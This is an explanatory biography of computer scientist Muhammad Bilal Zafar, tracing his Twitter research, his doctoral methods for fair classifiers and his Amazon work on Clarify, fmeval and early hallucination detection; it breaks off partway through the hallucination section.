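# Muhammad Bilal Zafar: career and research, from fair classifiers to language models

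## Who is Muhammad Bilal Zafar, and what did he study before fairness?

Muhammad Bilal Zafar is a Pakistani-born computer scientist and a professor at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. He is known mainly for his doctoral work on methods that train classifiers under fairness constraints and on the notion of disparate mistreatment, which means that a classifier's error rates differ between groups. After his doctorate he worked at Bosch and then at Amazon. Large language models are now a main subject of his group's research.

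A classifier is a program that learns from past cases to assign new cases to categories. A lender might train one on its old loans, using facts about each borrower and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". Training produces a dividing line between the two kinds of borrower, and the program grants or refuses a new loan depending on which side of the line the applicant falls. A sensitive attribute is a personal trait, such as gender or race, whose use in decisions is restricted by anti-discrimination law. Which traits count depends on the place and time. Zafar (2019) notes in his thesis, *Discrimination in Algorithmic Decision Making*, that US law added genetic information only in 2008 and that European Union law also covers language. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a prompt.

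### Career and collaborators

Zafar earned a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2012 at LUMS, a university in Lahore. He had a scholarship and has said he could never have afforded to go there without it. The same year he moved to Saarbrücken, Germany, where he was a doctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) until 2018. He received a master's from Saarland University in 2015 and a doctorate in 2019. He had already started as a research scientist at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence in Renningen when he defended his thesis on 4 February 2019. He stayed at Bosch until 2020, then worked in Berlin for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, until 2024. He has held his chair in Bochum since 1 April 2024, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Bilal Zafar Wants to Make AI Fairer*. He also belongs to RC Trust, a research centre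 run jointly by the universities in Bochum, Dortmund and Duisburg-Essen.

Krishna Gummadi and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, both of MPI-SWS, jointly advised Zafar's doctorate. Gummadi heads the institute's Networked Systems group and began his research by measuring very large internet systems. He co-authored nearly all of Zafar's papers from the MPI-SWS years, on both social media and fairness, while Gomez Rodriguez co-authored only papers on fairness.

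Isabel Valera, a specialist in fair machine learning at Saarland University and MPI-SWS, also wrote four papers with Zafar: the two versions of "Fairness Constraints" (2017 and 2019), the paper that introduced disparate mistreatment (2017), and "From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification" (2017). Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, co-wrote the last of these. He also worked with Zafar on papers about which personal data a fair procedure may use (2018), inequality indices as a measure of unfairness (2018), and randomness and diversity in automated decisions (2017), and on a workshop paper about comparing alternative models (2020).

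### Random tweets or expert tweets

Zafar's earliest listed work is about how internet connections with different delays interact. His first research at MPI-SWS was about Twitter.

In 2012 Twitter's users posted hundreds of millions of tweets a day, but very few organisations could access the full stream. Most researchers relied on a random 1% sample that Twitter provided free. In *On Sampling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2013), Ghosh, Zafar and colleagues asked whether a sample of similar size would be more useful if it came only from users whom others considered knowledgeable. Zafar, Bhattacharya and colleagues extended the comparison in *Sampling Content from Online Social Networks* (2015).

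To find experts, the researchers used Twitter Lists, which let users group accounts under headings such as "Music" or "Politics". They went through the first 50 million accounts on the site and counted an account as an expert if users had listed it at least 10 times under the same topic. This gave them 584,759 experts, including Barack Obama and the physics laboratory CERN. They collected everything these accounts posted in December 2012, about 63.5 million tweets, and reduced Twitter's random sample for that month to the same size.

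Paid raters then sorted 200 English tweets from each sample. They judged that 43% of the expert tweets held useful information on a specific topic, against 7% of the random ones. They classed 82% of the random tweets as conversation or babble. The team also checked a million links from each sample against blacklists of malicious pages and found 129 bad links in the expert sample and 1,520 in the random one. With samples this large, the twelvefold difference is unlikely to be chance, though only about 0.15% of the links in the random sample were bad.

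The longer article adds a finding about which accounts dominate a random sample of tweets. Such a sample differs from a random sample of people because an account that posts twice as often is twice as likely to appear. The 300 accounts that appeared most often were posting close to Twitter's limit of 1,000 tweets a day, and Zafar and colleagues found that most of the dominant accounts were marketers or campaigners. They called this "sampling spam" and took it to be a deliberate attempt to get into the sample. That motive is hard to establish, since one of the top five accounts did nothing but announce the time in Central Europe every minute.

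The expert sample still included what other users wrote, because experts passed it on. Non-experts had originally written 73% of the retweets in the sample. When the singer Jenni Rivera died in an air crash on 9 December 2012, a user with 180 followers posted the news first. An expert with 23,000 followers repeated it, and it appeared in the random sample only later, through someone who had retweeted the expert. The expert sample was also first for the other four sudden events that the team examined. Its lead was under two minutes in three of the five cases and more than ten minutes in the other two, one of which was the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Five events are too few to estimate the size of the advantage, but it is plausible that the expert sample would get news earlier, because the experts included news outlets and emergency-alert accounts.

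The two samples mostly agreed on mood. The researchers scored each tweet by how often its words occurred alongside happy rather than sad emoticons, and the two samples' hourly averages had a correlation of 0.886. The samples agreed less on particular subjects. The random sample was positive about the "fiscal cliff", the tax rises and spending cuts then due in the US, while the experts were neutral. The experts also scored as strongly negative on the film *Django Unchained*. When the team read the tweets, they found people discussing slavery and racism rather than disliking the film, so the score reflects a weakness of the method as much as a fact about experts.

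The researchers acknowledged that sampling from experts has drawbacks. Their experts had all joined Twitter early, so the set leaned heavily towards the US and other English-speaking countries. Unlike a random sample, an expert sample doesn't preserve the proportions of the whole network or adapt by itself as the network changes. Spammers could also create fake Lists to get into the sample if expert sampling became popular. Zafar and colleagues concluded that researchers need both kinds of sample, and in 2016 they took the expert approach further in *On the Wisdom of Experts vs. Crowds*, on finding trustworthy news about a given topic.

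### Information diets

After the sampling work, which compared streams of tweets, Zafar studied what individual users see. Newspaper readers all get the same pages, which editors have tried to balance, but each Twitter user shapes what they see by choosing whom to follow. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Information Diets of Social Media Users*, defined an information diet as the share of each topic in a set of messages. They used 18 topics, from politics and sports to religion and the paranormal, and measured what users produce and consume and what Twitter recommends to them.

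Tweets are short and full of slang, so software that reads the text often fails to identify the topic. The team instead inferred the topic of each hashtag or link from the experts who had posted it, out of a pool of 771,000, and skipped any posted by fewer than 10. For each topic, they calculated the fraction of these experts who belonged to it, divided that by the total number of experts on the topic, and chose the topic with the highest result. Without the division, nearly every hashtag and link would be assigned to the topics with the most experts. Suppose 20 experts post a hashtag, 10 from entertainment and 5 from science, and the pool holds 100,000 entertainment experts but only 10,000 in science. Entertainment scores 0.5/100,000 and science scores 0.25/10,000, which is five times as high, so the hashtag is classified as science.

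On 200 popular hashtags, the method named a topic for 98%, compared with 22.5% for the commercial service AlchemyAPI. Raters found the topic relevant for 59% of the hashtags that the method labelled, compared with 44% for AlchemyAPI. On 200 randomly chosen hashtags, the method's accuracy was about 50%, slightly below AlchemyAPI's. Some of the method's errors will cancel out over thousands of tweets, but any that consistently favour one topic will not, so the exact topic shares in a user's diet deserve some caution.

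For comparison, the team had raters classify the articles in three days of print editions of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *The Economist*. Politics and law took up 29% of the *New York Times*, 38% of the *Post* and 35% of *The Economist*. Coverage was uneven, but the 12 smallest topics still made up 25% of the *New York Times* and 17% of each of the other two.

On Twitter, popular accounts concentrated on a few topics, and news organisations covered a smaller range than they did in print. Most users got much of their information from one or two topics and saw very little about subjects such as health or the environment unless they had sought them out. Twitter's recommendations widened the mix, because they suggested material popular among a user's contacts, who had interests of their own. This is evidence against the common fear that recommendation systems always narrow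 what people see, but only as regards topics. The method cannot detect whether a user who gets half their information from politics is getting all of that half from one party.

### Political bias in search

*Quantifying Search Bias* (2017), a later study by Kulshrestha, Eslami and five colleagues, including Zafar, examined party leaning in search results on social media. People search these sites for candidates and political events, and the top results can shape their opinions. Those results may lean towards one side because of the pool of tweets that match the query or because of the system that ranks them. The researchers built a framework that measures the bias from each source separately.

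A hypothetical example shows why the separation matters. Suppose 70% of the tweets matching a query lean Democratic. If seven of the top ten results also lean Democratic, the ranking has only reproduced the skew in the matching tweets. If nine do, the ranking has increased the skew. If five do, the user sees an even split that does not exist among the matching tweets. Someone who looked only at the top ten would call the five-five split unbiased and blame the ranking for the skew in the other two cases, even though it added none when seven results leaned Democratic.

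The team applied the framework to Twitter searches about the 2016 US presidential primaries and found that both the pool of tweets and the ranking algorithm contributed to the bias that users saw. The bias scores depend on labels for the political leaning of each result, so mistakes in the labels directly affect the scores. The team also discussed how a search page could signal the bias to its users, and a 2019 extension compared Twitter's search with Google's.

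In between, Zafar was first author of "Message Impartiality in Social Media Discussions" (2016), with Gummadi and the computational linguist Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil. The paper scored individual messages for impartiality, whereas most research on polarisation sorted people into camps. The less a message's wording revealed its author's side, the more impartial it was considered. Partial messages were about twice as likely to spread, even after the researchers controlled for author and topic.

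### The overlap with fairness, and two awards

Zafar's research on social media overlapped with his early work on fairness. He presented his first work on fairness constraints at a workshop in Lille in July 2015, two months after the information-diet paper came out and well before the one on search. In the winter of 2015–16 he was a teaching assistant for a course on bias, fairness and transparency in human and algorithmic decisions. In his thesis, however, he lists the social-media papers as additional publications that the thesis does not draw on.

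This earlier work still resembles the research on fairness. In the studies of diets and of search, the researchers measured a skew that a user can hardly notice alone, because each user sees only one feed or one page of results. Kulshrestha and colleagues wanted to raise awareness of the imbalance, and they put a tool online that let Twitter users measure their own diets. It stopped working after Twitter restricted access to its data in 2023. A rejected loan applicant is in a similar position, since nobody can tell from one refusal how the lender treats whole groups. The sampling study fits less well, because it dealt with useful content and spam. Gummadi still treated the subjects as related, and MPI-SWS's *Krishna Gummadi's Short Bio* places the credibility of online crowds and the fairness of machine decisions within the same programme on "social computing".

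*Strength in Numbers*, by Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues, won the best paper award at COSN 2015, a conference on online social networks. Zafar was the third of eight authors. Existing defences against fake accounts that distort online ratings tried to identify individual fakes, which a careful attacker can disguise. *Strength in Numbers* proposed Stamper, a system that looks for signs of tampering in the crowd's ratings as a whole.

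In 2021 the Max Planck Society gave Zafar an Otto Hahn Medal, its annual award for outstanding work by young scientists. According to MPI-SWS's *News 2021*, he received it for his work on "responsible and trustworthy AI systems that can help reduce discrimination and polarisation in society".

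## What did his doctoral work on fair classifiers contribute?

Zafar's doctoral research produced a method for training common classifiers under a limit on unfairness, and three new definitions of unfairness. He and his co-authors published this work in three papers in 2017, which his thesis brings together.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US anti-discrimination law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and computer scientists had already turned both into tests for classifiers. Disparate treatment occurs when changing only a person's sensitive attribute changes the decision. A classifier that never receives the attribute always passes this test. Disparate impact occurs when groups receive the favourable decision at different rates, whatever the reason. For hiring, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's suggested 80% rule is that the less successful group's acceptance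 rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. An employer who hires 50% of white applicants and 10% of black applicants has a ratio of 20% and fails the rule.

Hiding a sensitive attribute such as gender from a classifier doesn't prevent disparate impact. If lenders once turned women down unfairly, a classifier that learns from their decisions can repeat the pattern through features that correlate with gender. A lower threshold for women would even out the approval rates, but the classifier would then have to use gender in its decisions, which is disparate treatment. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) wanted to avoid both. Their classifiers use the sensitive attribute during training to find a suitable decision boundary, but not when deciding about a new person.

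Passing the disparate treatment test does not by itself show that a classifier is fair. Zafar acknowledges in his thesis that a lender who deliberately uses neighbourhood as a substitute for race would pass. He relies on the disparate impact test to expose such cases.

### Decision boundary covariance

The parameters θ set the classifier's dividing line. Training means finding the θ that gives the lowest loss L(θ), which measures how badly the classifier fits the past cases. For logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard methods, the loss is convex. It is shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point.

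The 80% rule is not convex. It depends only on how many people from each group are on the favourable side of the line, so a small shift of the line usually leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio jumps when the line passes someone. Where the ratio is flat, the program has no slope to follow and can get stuck far from the best solution.

Zafar and his co-authors replaced the head count with a measure of distance. Let zᵢ be 0 or 1 depending on person i's group, let z̄ be the average of these values, and let d_θ(xᵢ) be the person's signed distance from the line, positive on the favourable side. The covariance between group and distance is the average of (z − z̄)(d − d̄). Multiplying out the second bracket gives the average of (z − z̄)d, minus d̄ times the average of (z − z̄). That last average is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. What remains is the decision boundary covariance:

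(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d_θ(xᵢ)

With two groups of sizes N₀ and N₁, the covariance equals N₀N₁/N² times the difference between their average distances from the line. A covariance of zero therefore means that the two groups have the same average distance. In a linear classifier, a weighted sum of the features, θᵀx, serves as the distance. The covariance is then linear in θ, so limiting it keeps the problem convex.

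The researchers used the covariance in two ways. The first is to look for the most accurate classifier within a fairness limit c:

minimise L(θ), subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d_θ(xᵢ) ≤ c

The second is to look for the fairest classifier within an accuracy limit, where θ* is the ordinary classifier and γ is the extra loss that the user will tolerate:

minimise |(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d_θ(xᵢ)|, subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*)

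The second version follows the legal defence of "business necessity", under which an employer may justify some disparate impact by the needs of the job but must choose the option with the least disparity. Zafar and his colleagues knew of no earlier work on fair classifiers that addressed this defence. They also offered a variant that limits the loss for individual people, so that the new classifier still accepts those whom the ordinary one accepted.

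The accuracy lost by making a classifier fairer depends on how strongly group and label are correlated. On artificial data with a moderate correlation, making acceptance rates nearly equal lowered accuracy from 0.87 to 0.74, and with a stronger correlation it fell to 0.60. The loss was smaller on the Adult dataset, a standard set of 45,222 people used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Zafar reports that an ordinary logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.846 and gave the positive label to 26% of men and 8% of women. With the covariance limit, and with gender as an input, the gap between men and women fell from 18 percentage points to 9 and accuracy fell to 0.839. A rival method that sets a separate threshold for each group cut the gap to 1 point, with an accuracy of 0.828.

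Using a second dataset to predict which of a bank's 41,188 clients would take up a term deposit, the researchers found that equal rates can leave nobody better off. The sensitive attribute was age, and the ordinary classifier favoured clients under 25 or over 60. The constrained classifiers evened out the rates by rejecting some of these clients, without accepting more of the others. A bank would hardly want to lose likely customers this way, and the result led the researchers to their second formulation.

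### How well does covariance stand in for fairness?

Equal average distances do not guarantee equal acceptance rates. In an extreme example from Zafar's thesis, five women score −1 and one scores 5, while ten men are spread evenly around 0, so both groups average 0. With the line at 0, the covariance is zero, yet the classifier accepts half of the men and only one woman in six. Zafar responds that outliers harm any kind of learning and can be removed before training. This works for a stray value, but in lopsided data such as incomes, the extreme values often belong to real people.

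Another problem is that the constraint does not depend on the classifier's threshold, as *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) points out after deriving the same constraint by a different route. Raising the threshold reduces everyone's distance by the same amount, so the difference between the group averages does not change, but the acceptance rates do. The constraint therefore affects the tilt of the dividing line but not its position, and the same covariance can occur with many different gaps in acceptance rates.

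Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a model can satisfy many of the relaxed constraints then in use and still be "surprisingly unfair", and they proposed a method with theoretical guarantees instead. Zafar's covariance is one such relaxation. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) classes it as linear because it replaces the yes-or-no decision with the classifier's raw score. Zafar had already acknowledged, in both the 2017 paper and the thesis, that he had only observed the link between lower covariance and smaller gaps in experiments and had not proved it. Anyone who uses the method should therefore check the acceptance rates after training rather than rely on the value of c.

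*Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) also compares Zafar's method unfavourably with a newer one. On a fair logistic regression problem, his approximation ended up close to the solution in which every weight is zero. That solution gives everyone the same score, which is perfectly fair but useless for prediction. The paper's own, tighter relaxation had a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy. However, models that met strict fairness constraints in training tended to put many people almost exactly on the decision boundary, where a slight change in the data could undo the fairness. After an adjustment, the new method also did better than Zafar's on unseen data.

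### Disparate mistreatment

In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) proposed testing classifiers for disparate mistreatment by comparing error rates between groups. This was an alternative to requiring equal acceptance rates, which is sensible when past decisions are suspect but can force a classifier to reject qualified people because of their group when the labels are reliable. The paper received an honourable mention at that year's World Wide Web Conference.

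Their example, which Zafar repeats in his thesis, uses three imaginary classifiers that decide whether the police should stop a pedestrian on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon.

| Pedestrian | Bulge in clothing | Near a crime scene | Armed | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Man 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | let go |
| Man 3 | no | yes | no | stop | let go | stop |
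| Woman 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | let go | stop |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Woman 3 | no | no | yes | let go | stop | let go |

The false positive rate here is the share of unarmed people the classifier flags to be stopped, and the false negative rate is the share of armed people it does not flag.

C1 stops the one unarmed man and the one unarmed woman, so the false positive rate is 1.0 for both groups. It stops both armed men but only one of the two armed women, so the false negative rate is 0 for men and 0.5 for women, which is disparate mistreatment. C1 also has disparate impact, because it stops all of the men but two-thirds of the women. It has no disparate treatment, because men and women with the same features get the same decision.

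C2 is right about every man but wrong about two of the three women. Its false positive rates are 0 for men and 1.0 for women, and its false negative rates are 0 and 0.5. Yet it stops two men and two women, so a test for disparate impact finds nothing wrong. This is the best argument for the new definition. (C2 does have disparate treatment, since it stops Man 1 but not Woman 1.)

C3 has a false positive rate of 1.0 and a false negative rate of 0.5 for both sexes, and it stops two men and two women, so it shows neither disparate mistreatment nor disparate impact. But it stops Woman 2 and lets Man 2 go although they have the same features, which is disparate treatment. It also gets four of its six decisions wrong, which shows that equal error rates don't make a classifier good.

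Which error matters depends on the use. For pretrial detention, one might insist on equal false positive rates, to avoid locking up innocent people from one group more often than another. For loans, equal false negative rates protect creditworthy applicants. Measuring either rate requires knowing the correct outcomes. A search shows whether a person has a weapon, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

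To train a classifier without disparate mistreatment, the researchers changed the covariance so that only misclassified people count. They replaced the distance d with

g = min(0, y·d)

where y is the true label, 1 or −1. For a correct decision, y and d have the same sign, their product is positive and g is 0. For a wrong decision, g is minus the distance by which the person is on the wrong side. Restricting the sum to people with a true label of −1 gives a stand-in for false positives, and restricting it to those with a true label of 1 gives one for false negatives.

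The new constraint is no longer convex, because it subtracts one group's curved function from the other's. The researchers used a heuristic for such "convex-concave" problems. It works well in practice but does not guarantee the best solution overall, so Zafar advises running it from several random starting points and keeping the best result.

### The COMPAS experiment

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased against black defendants, and published data on people it had assessed in Broward County, Florida. Zafar and colleagues used the data on the 5,278 black and white defendants to train their own classifiers, rather than testing COMPAS itself. The inputs were age, gender, race, number of earlier offences and degree of the charge, and the positive label meant reoffending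 within two years.

Without constraints, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.668, compared with 0.53 for always predicting "will not reoffend". It wrongly marked black defendants as future offenders about twice as often as white ones (false positive rates of 0.35 and 0.17), and it missed white reoffenders about twice as often as black ones (false negative rates of 0.61 and 0.31).

The team compared its method with one that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro had developed at the same time, based on nearly the same idea of fairness. The other method sets different thresholds for different groups after training, without changing the training itself. Zafar repeated the comparison in his thesis. The gaps below are the black rate minus the white rate.

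| Reported by | Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar and colleagues | No constraint | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| | Both constraints, with race | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| | Hardt, Price and Srebro | 0.645 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Zafar, thesis | No constraint | 0.664 | 0.18 | −0.29 |
| | Both constraints, with race | 0.654 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| | Hardt, Price and Srebro | 0.632 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
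| | Both constraints, without race | 0.662 | 0.16 | −0.28 |

In the first round, neither method was clearly better. Zafar's gave up less accuracy but left a sizeable gap in false negatives, which the researchers attributed to having only 2,639 training cases. An error in the formula for false positives, which the thesis corrects, was probably another cause. The formula used the average group value z̄ of the whole dataset instead of the average among people who did not reoffend, so it could not fully remove the gap when groups reoffended at different rates, as they did here (52% and 39%). In the second round, Zafar's method nearly closed both gaps and was about two points more accurate than its rival.

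The last row is the most damaging for Zafar's method. All the other constrained classifiers in the table used race as an input, so they avoided disparate mistreatment but not disparate treatment. The method's main selling point was that it could avoid both, but without race it barely narrowed the gaps. Zafar suspected that the four remaining features were too few. On data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, with 19 features, the method worked without race, reducing the false positive gap from 0.27 to 0.05 and the false negative gap from −0.12 to 0.04, but accuracy fell from 0.751 to 0.642.

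### Are equal error rates the right goal?

Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that some fairness goals conflict. If groups differ in how often they reoffend, an imperfect classifier cannot in general have the same false positive and false negative rates for each group and also make equally trustworthy predictions for each group.

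The COMPAS reoffending rates show why. Suppose a classifier had a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.4 for everyone. Of 100 black defendants, 52 reoffend, and the classifier would correctly flag about 31 of them and wrongly flag about 14 others. Of 100 white defendants, 39 reoffend, and it would correctly flag about 23 of them and wrongly flag about 18 others. Its flags would then be wrong 32% of the time for black defendants and 44% for white ones. Zafar and colleagues acknowledged these results and argued that it was still worth finding out how close a classifier could get.

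In 2018, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel questioned whether classifiers should aim for equal error rates. Zafar discusses their argument in his thesis, and Goel was one of its four reviewers. When groups reoffend at different rates, even very good predictions will usually produce different false positive rates. In a group with more high-risk people, a larger share of those who happen not to reoffend will have been above the risk threshold. A gap in error rates may then reflect the makeup of the groups rather than a fault in the classifier, and closing it can mean treating people with the same risk differently.

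Zafar did not try to rebut this. He added a related finding from the paper on inequality indices he had co-written, that removing a gap in false positive rates can make outcomes less fair between individuals. He concluded that no single measure will suit every case and that people should study the setting before choosing one. This is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest choice to whoever builds the system.

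### Preferred treatment and preferred impact

The third paper replaces the requirement of equality with a standard based on what each group would choose for itself. Zafar illustrates this with an imaginary set of 300 men and 300 women, of whom 100 men and 200 women deserve the favourable decision. One feature identifies the deserving women and a different one identifies the deserving men.

The best single rule that ignores gender accepts all 200 deserving women and no men, and is 83% accurate. If the rule must also accept men and women at the same rate, it accepts 22% of each and accuracy drops to 72%. Separate rules for men and women accept exactly the deserving people, 33% of the men and 67% of the women.

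The separate rules violate both older standards, since they use gender and produce unequal acceptance rates, but they satisfy two looser ones. Preferred treatment, which relaxes the ban on disparate treatment, means that no group would get more favourable decisions under another group's rule. It comes from the economic idea of an "envy-free" division, in which nobody would rather have someone else's share. Preferred impact relaxes the ban on disparate impact by requiring only that every group do at least as well as it would under equal acceptance rates. In the example, both groups have acceptance rates above 22%.

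On the Adult data, classifiers that had to satisfy both of the new, looser standards were slightly less accurate than those with equal treatment and equal rates. In theory, the looser standards should never reduce accuracy more than the older ones, because any classifier that meets an older standard also meets its looser counterpart. Zafar thought the reason might be that each group's rule is trained only on that group's data.

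The standards also apply to groups, not individuals. In a variant of the example, 30% of men succeed under the men's rule and only 10% under the women's, but some of the men who fail would have succeeded under the women's rule. Separate rules may also be open to legal challenge in the US, where courts look very critically at any explicit use of traits such as race. Preferred impact permits wide gaps, such as 33% versus 67%, as long as no group falls below the equal-rates baseline. Zafar accepts that equal rates may be the better goal when the purpose is to make up for past discrimination.

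## What did he work on at Bosch and Amazon Web Services?

There is little public information about Zafar's time at Bosch. The dblp bibliography page *Muhammad Bilal Zafar* lists four papers for 2019 and 2020, all co-written with his doctoral adviser Gummadi. Three continue his earlier research on search bias and fair classifiers. The fourth is about explaining models and making them robust, two subjects he later worked on at Amazon. The titles don't show what he did for Bosch's products.

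Zafar was an applied scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Underline's speaker profile of him. He worked on products there and kept publishing on fairness. He co-wrote work on fair Bayesian optimisation (2021), which brings fairness into the automatic search for a model's best settings. He also co-wrote work on pairwise fairness for ordinal regression (2022), which deals with predicting ordered categories such as grades, and on fair PCA (2023), a way of compressing data.

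### SageMaker Clarify

SageMaker is Amazon's service for building, training and running machine-learning models. In December 2020 AWS added Clarify, which measures bias in data and models and estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, explained how it works. Zafar is one of the paper's 21 authors, so his own share is impossible to isolate. (The first author is Michaela Hardt, not the Moritz Hardt whose method competed with Zafar's.)

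A customer supplies a dataset and a configuration file that specifies the model, the groups to compare and the measures to compute. Clarify starts a temporary copy of the model, sends it the data, collects the predictions and writes a report. Because it uses a copy, the analysis doesn't interfere with the version serving real users.

Some of the bias measures need only the data, so a customer can check them before training. Let q_a be the share of the advantaged group with the favourable label, and q_d the same share for the group that may be at a disadvantage. The difference in labels is

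DPL = q_a − q_d

Other measures compare the trained model's predictions. If q̂_a and q̂_d are the shares that receive a favourable prediction, disparate impact is

DI = q̂_d / q̂_a

The 80% rule uses this ratio. Clarify also compares the groups' recall (one minus the false negative rate), which covers part of what Zafar had called disparate mistreatment. Clarify measures unfairness but, unlike his doctoral method, does not train a fairer classifier.

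Hardt and colleagues demonstrated the tool on 1,000 German credit applications, about 97% of them from foreign workers. The labels differed little between foreign workers and others (DPL was −0.055), but the trained model's DI was 0.73, which fails the 80% rule. The rates of favourable predictions differed by 0.27. Given these two figures, the model must have approved practically all of the other applicants and 73% of the foreign workers. But only about 30 applicants in the whole dataset were not foreign workers, so the result depends on very few people.

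The report on this one model listed 19 measures, with mixed results. The model's recall was lower for foreign workers, but a larger share of its approvals for them were correct. The team had considered offering fewer measures but decided against it because the right measure depends on the application. The paper leaves that choice to human judgement, as Zafar's thesis had.

### Explaining and monitoring a model

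Clarify estimates each feature's importance using KernelSHAP, which is based on a game-theory rule for dividing a payout among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a score of 0.3. Adding one person's income raises the score to 0.5, adding only their savings raises it to 0.4, and adding both raises it to 0.8. Income contributes 0.2 if it is added first and 0.4 if it is added after savings, so its importance is the average, 0.3. By the same reasoning, the importance of savings is 0.2. The two add up to the full rise of 0.5.

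With 50 features there are about a quadrillion combinations to try, so KernelSHAP estimates the averages from a sample of them. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works with almost any model, but it is slower than versions designed for one type of model.

Clarify can also repeat its checks on a schedule after a model goes into use. For bias, the customer sets an acceptable range for the chosen measure. Clarify resamples the new data many times to get a 95% bootstrap interval, a range of plausible values for the measure, and raises an alert only if the whole interval is outside the acceptable range. This prevents false alarms when there is little data, but a real change affecting a small group may take longer to detect.

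Clarify monitors feature importance by comparing the new ranking of features with the original one. It adds up the features' original importance scores in their new order, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the result by the same sum for the original order. An unchanged ranking scores 1, and a score below 0.90 triggers an alert. This threshold allows some reordering. If three features have importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first two swap places, the score is about 0.91 and Clarify sends no alert.

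### How customers used it

In the first few months, 64% of Clarify jobs computed feature importance and 36% computed bias. Monitoring accounted for 42% of all jobs, which Hardt and colleagues took as a sign that customers had reached a mature stage. However, 54% of the feature-importance jobs came from AutoPilot, a SageMaker tool that builds models automatically, so the figures do not show how many people deliberately sought an explanation.

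Speed was an early problem, as KernelSHAP took more than 13 hours to explain 100,000 predictions on one machine. A new version running on two machines took 3 hours and 17 minutes, partly because it used processor cores the old one had left idle. Half of customers' jobs finished within 4 minutes.

The team's main usability lesson was that it could not rely on documentation. Customers had to write the configuration file by hand and often made mistakes. Some files had faulty syntax, and others specified the wrong column or label. The second kind of mistake is arguably worse in a fairness check because the job may still produce a normal-looking report. The team added menus and automatic configuration, which, along with other improvements, helped cut failure rates by 75%. Customers also asked which bias measure mattered for them, but the menus could not help them decide that.

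Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. On the same date, AWS closed Model Monitor, the service that runs the scheduled checks, to new customers, according to its *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*. Zafar had co-written a paper on that service too. AWS now advises customers to calculate the bias measures themselves, since the formulas are standard arithmetic, and to use the open-source SHAP library directly. But Hardt and colleagues had built Clarify because customers found it tedious to piece such tools together.

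### fmeval

Clarify's original measures suit models that make a yes-or-no decision or predict a number. For language models, AWS built an open-source library called fmeval. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) describes the library. Zafar is a co-author and did his part of the work while at Amazon.

The library tests accuracy, factual knowledge, toxic language, stereotyping and robustness to small changes such as typing errors. For stereotyping, it measures how often the model gives a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence in a pair. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

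In a trial on seven anonymised models, three had high recall, meaning their output contained the words of the correct answer, but scored much lower on the other accuracy measures. The team read the outputs and found non-standard answers that a person would probably reject, a problem that a user looking only at recall would have missed.

Schwöbel and colleagues acknowledged several limits. The built-in tests cover only English. The stereotypes in them are American, paid workers in the US wrote them down, and some of the pairs are invalid. The library runs fixed benchmarks and does not check a model's answers as users receive them. It also had no dedicated test for hallucinations, though the team planned to add one. As of 2026, AWS still recommends fmeval for language models hosted on SageMaker.

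### Detecting hallucinations before the answer

A hallucination is a fluent but factually wrong statement by a language model. When researchers asked the model Falcon-7B where Tsar Peter I was born, it output "1984", followed by a description of a degree from a Croatian university. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2024) examines whether such errors can be detected from a model's internal workings. Zafar did most of his work on the paper at Amazon. Later, in Bochum, he studied hallucinations in languages with little training data.

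The researchers tested six models from the OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon families on questions drawn from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and from lists of capitals, company founders and birthplaces. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, ignoring case. The three authors checked 100 of Falcon-40B's trivia answers by hand and found that this rule had classified 98 correctly. In one of the two failures, the model had only repeated a question about the "1st Earl of Stockton", which counted as correct because "Earl of Stockton" was an accepted answer.

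A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Snyder and colleagues recorded four signals after the model had read the question and before it produced the first token of its answer:

- The probabilities that the model gives to each possible first token. They expected these to be more spread out when the model was unsure.
- The influence of each token in the question on the first answer token, which they estimated with a method called Integrated Gradients. They expected a correct answer to depend on a few key words.
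- The self-attention scores in the model's last layer, which control how much it draws on different parts of the text.
- The activations in the fully connected part of that layer, which are the numbers it computes from the text so far.

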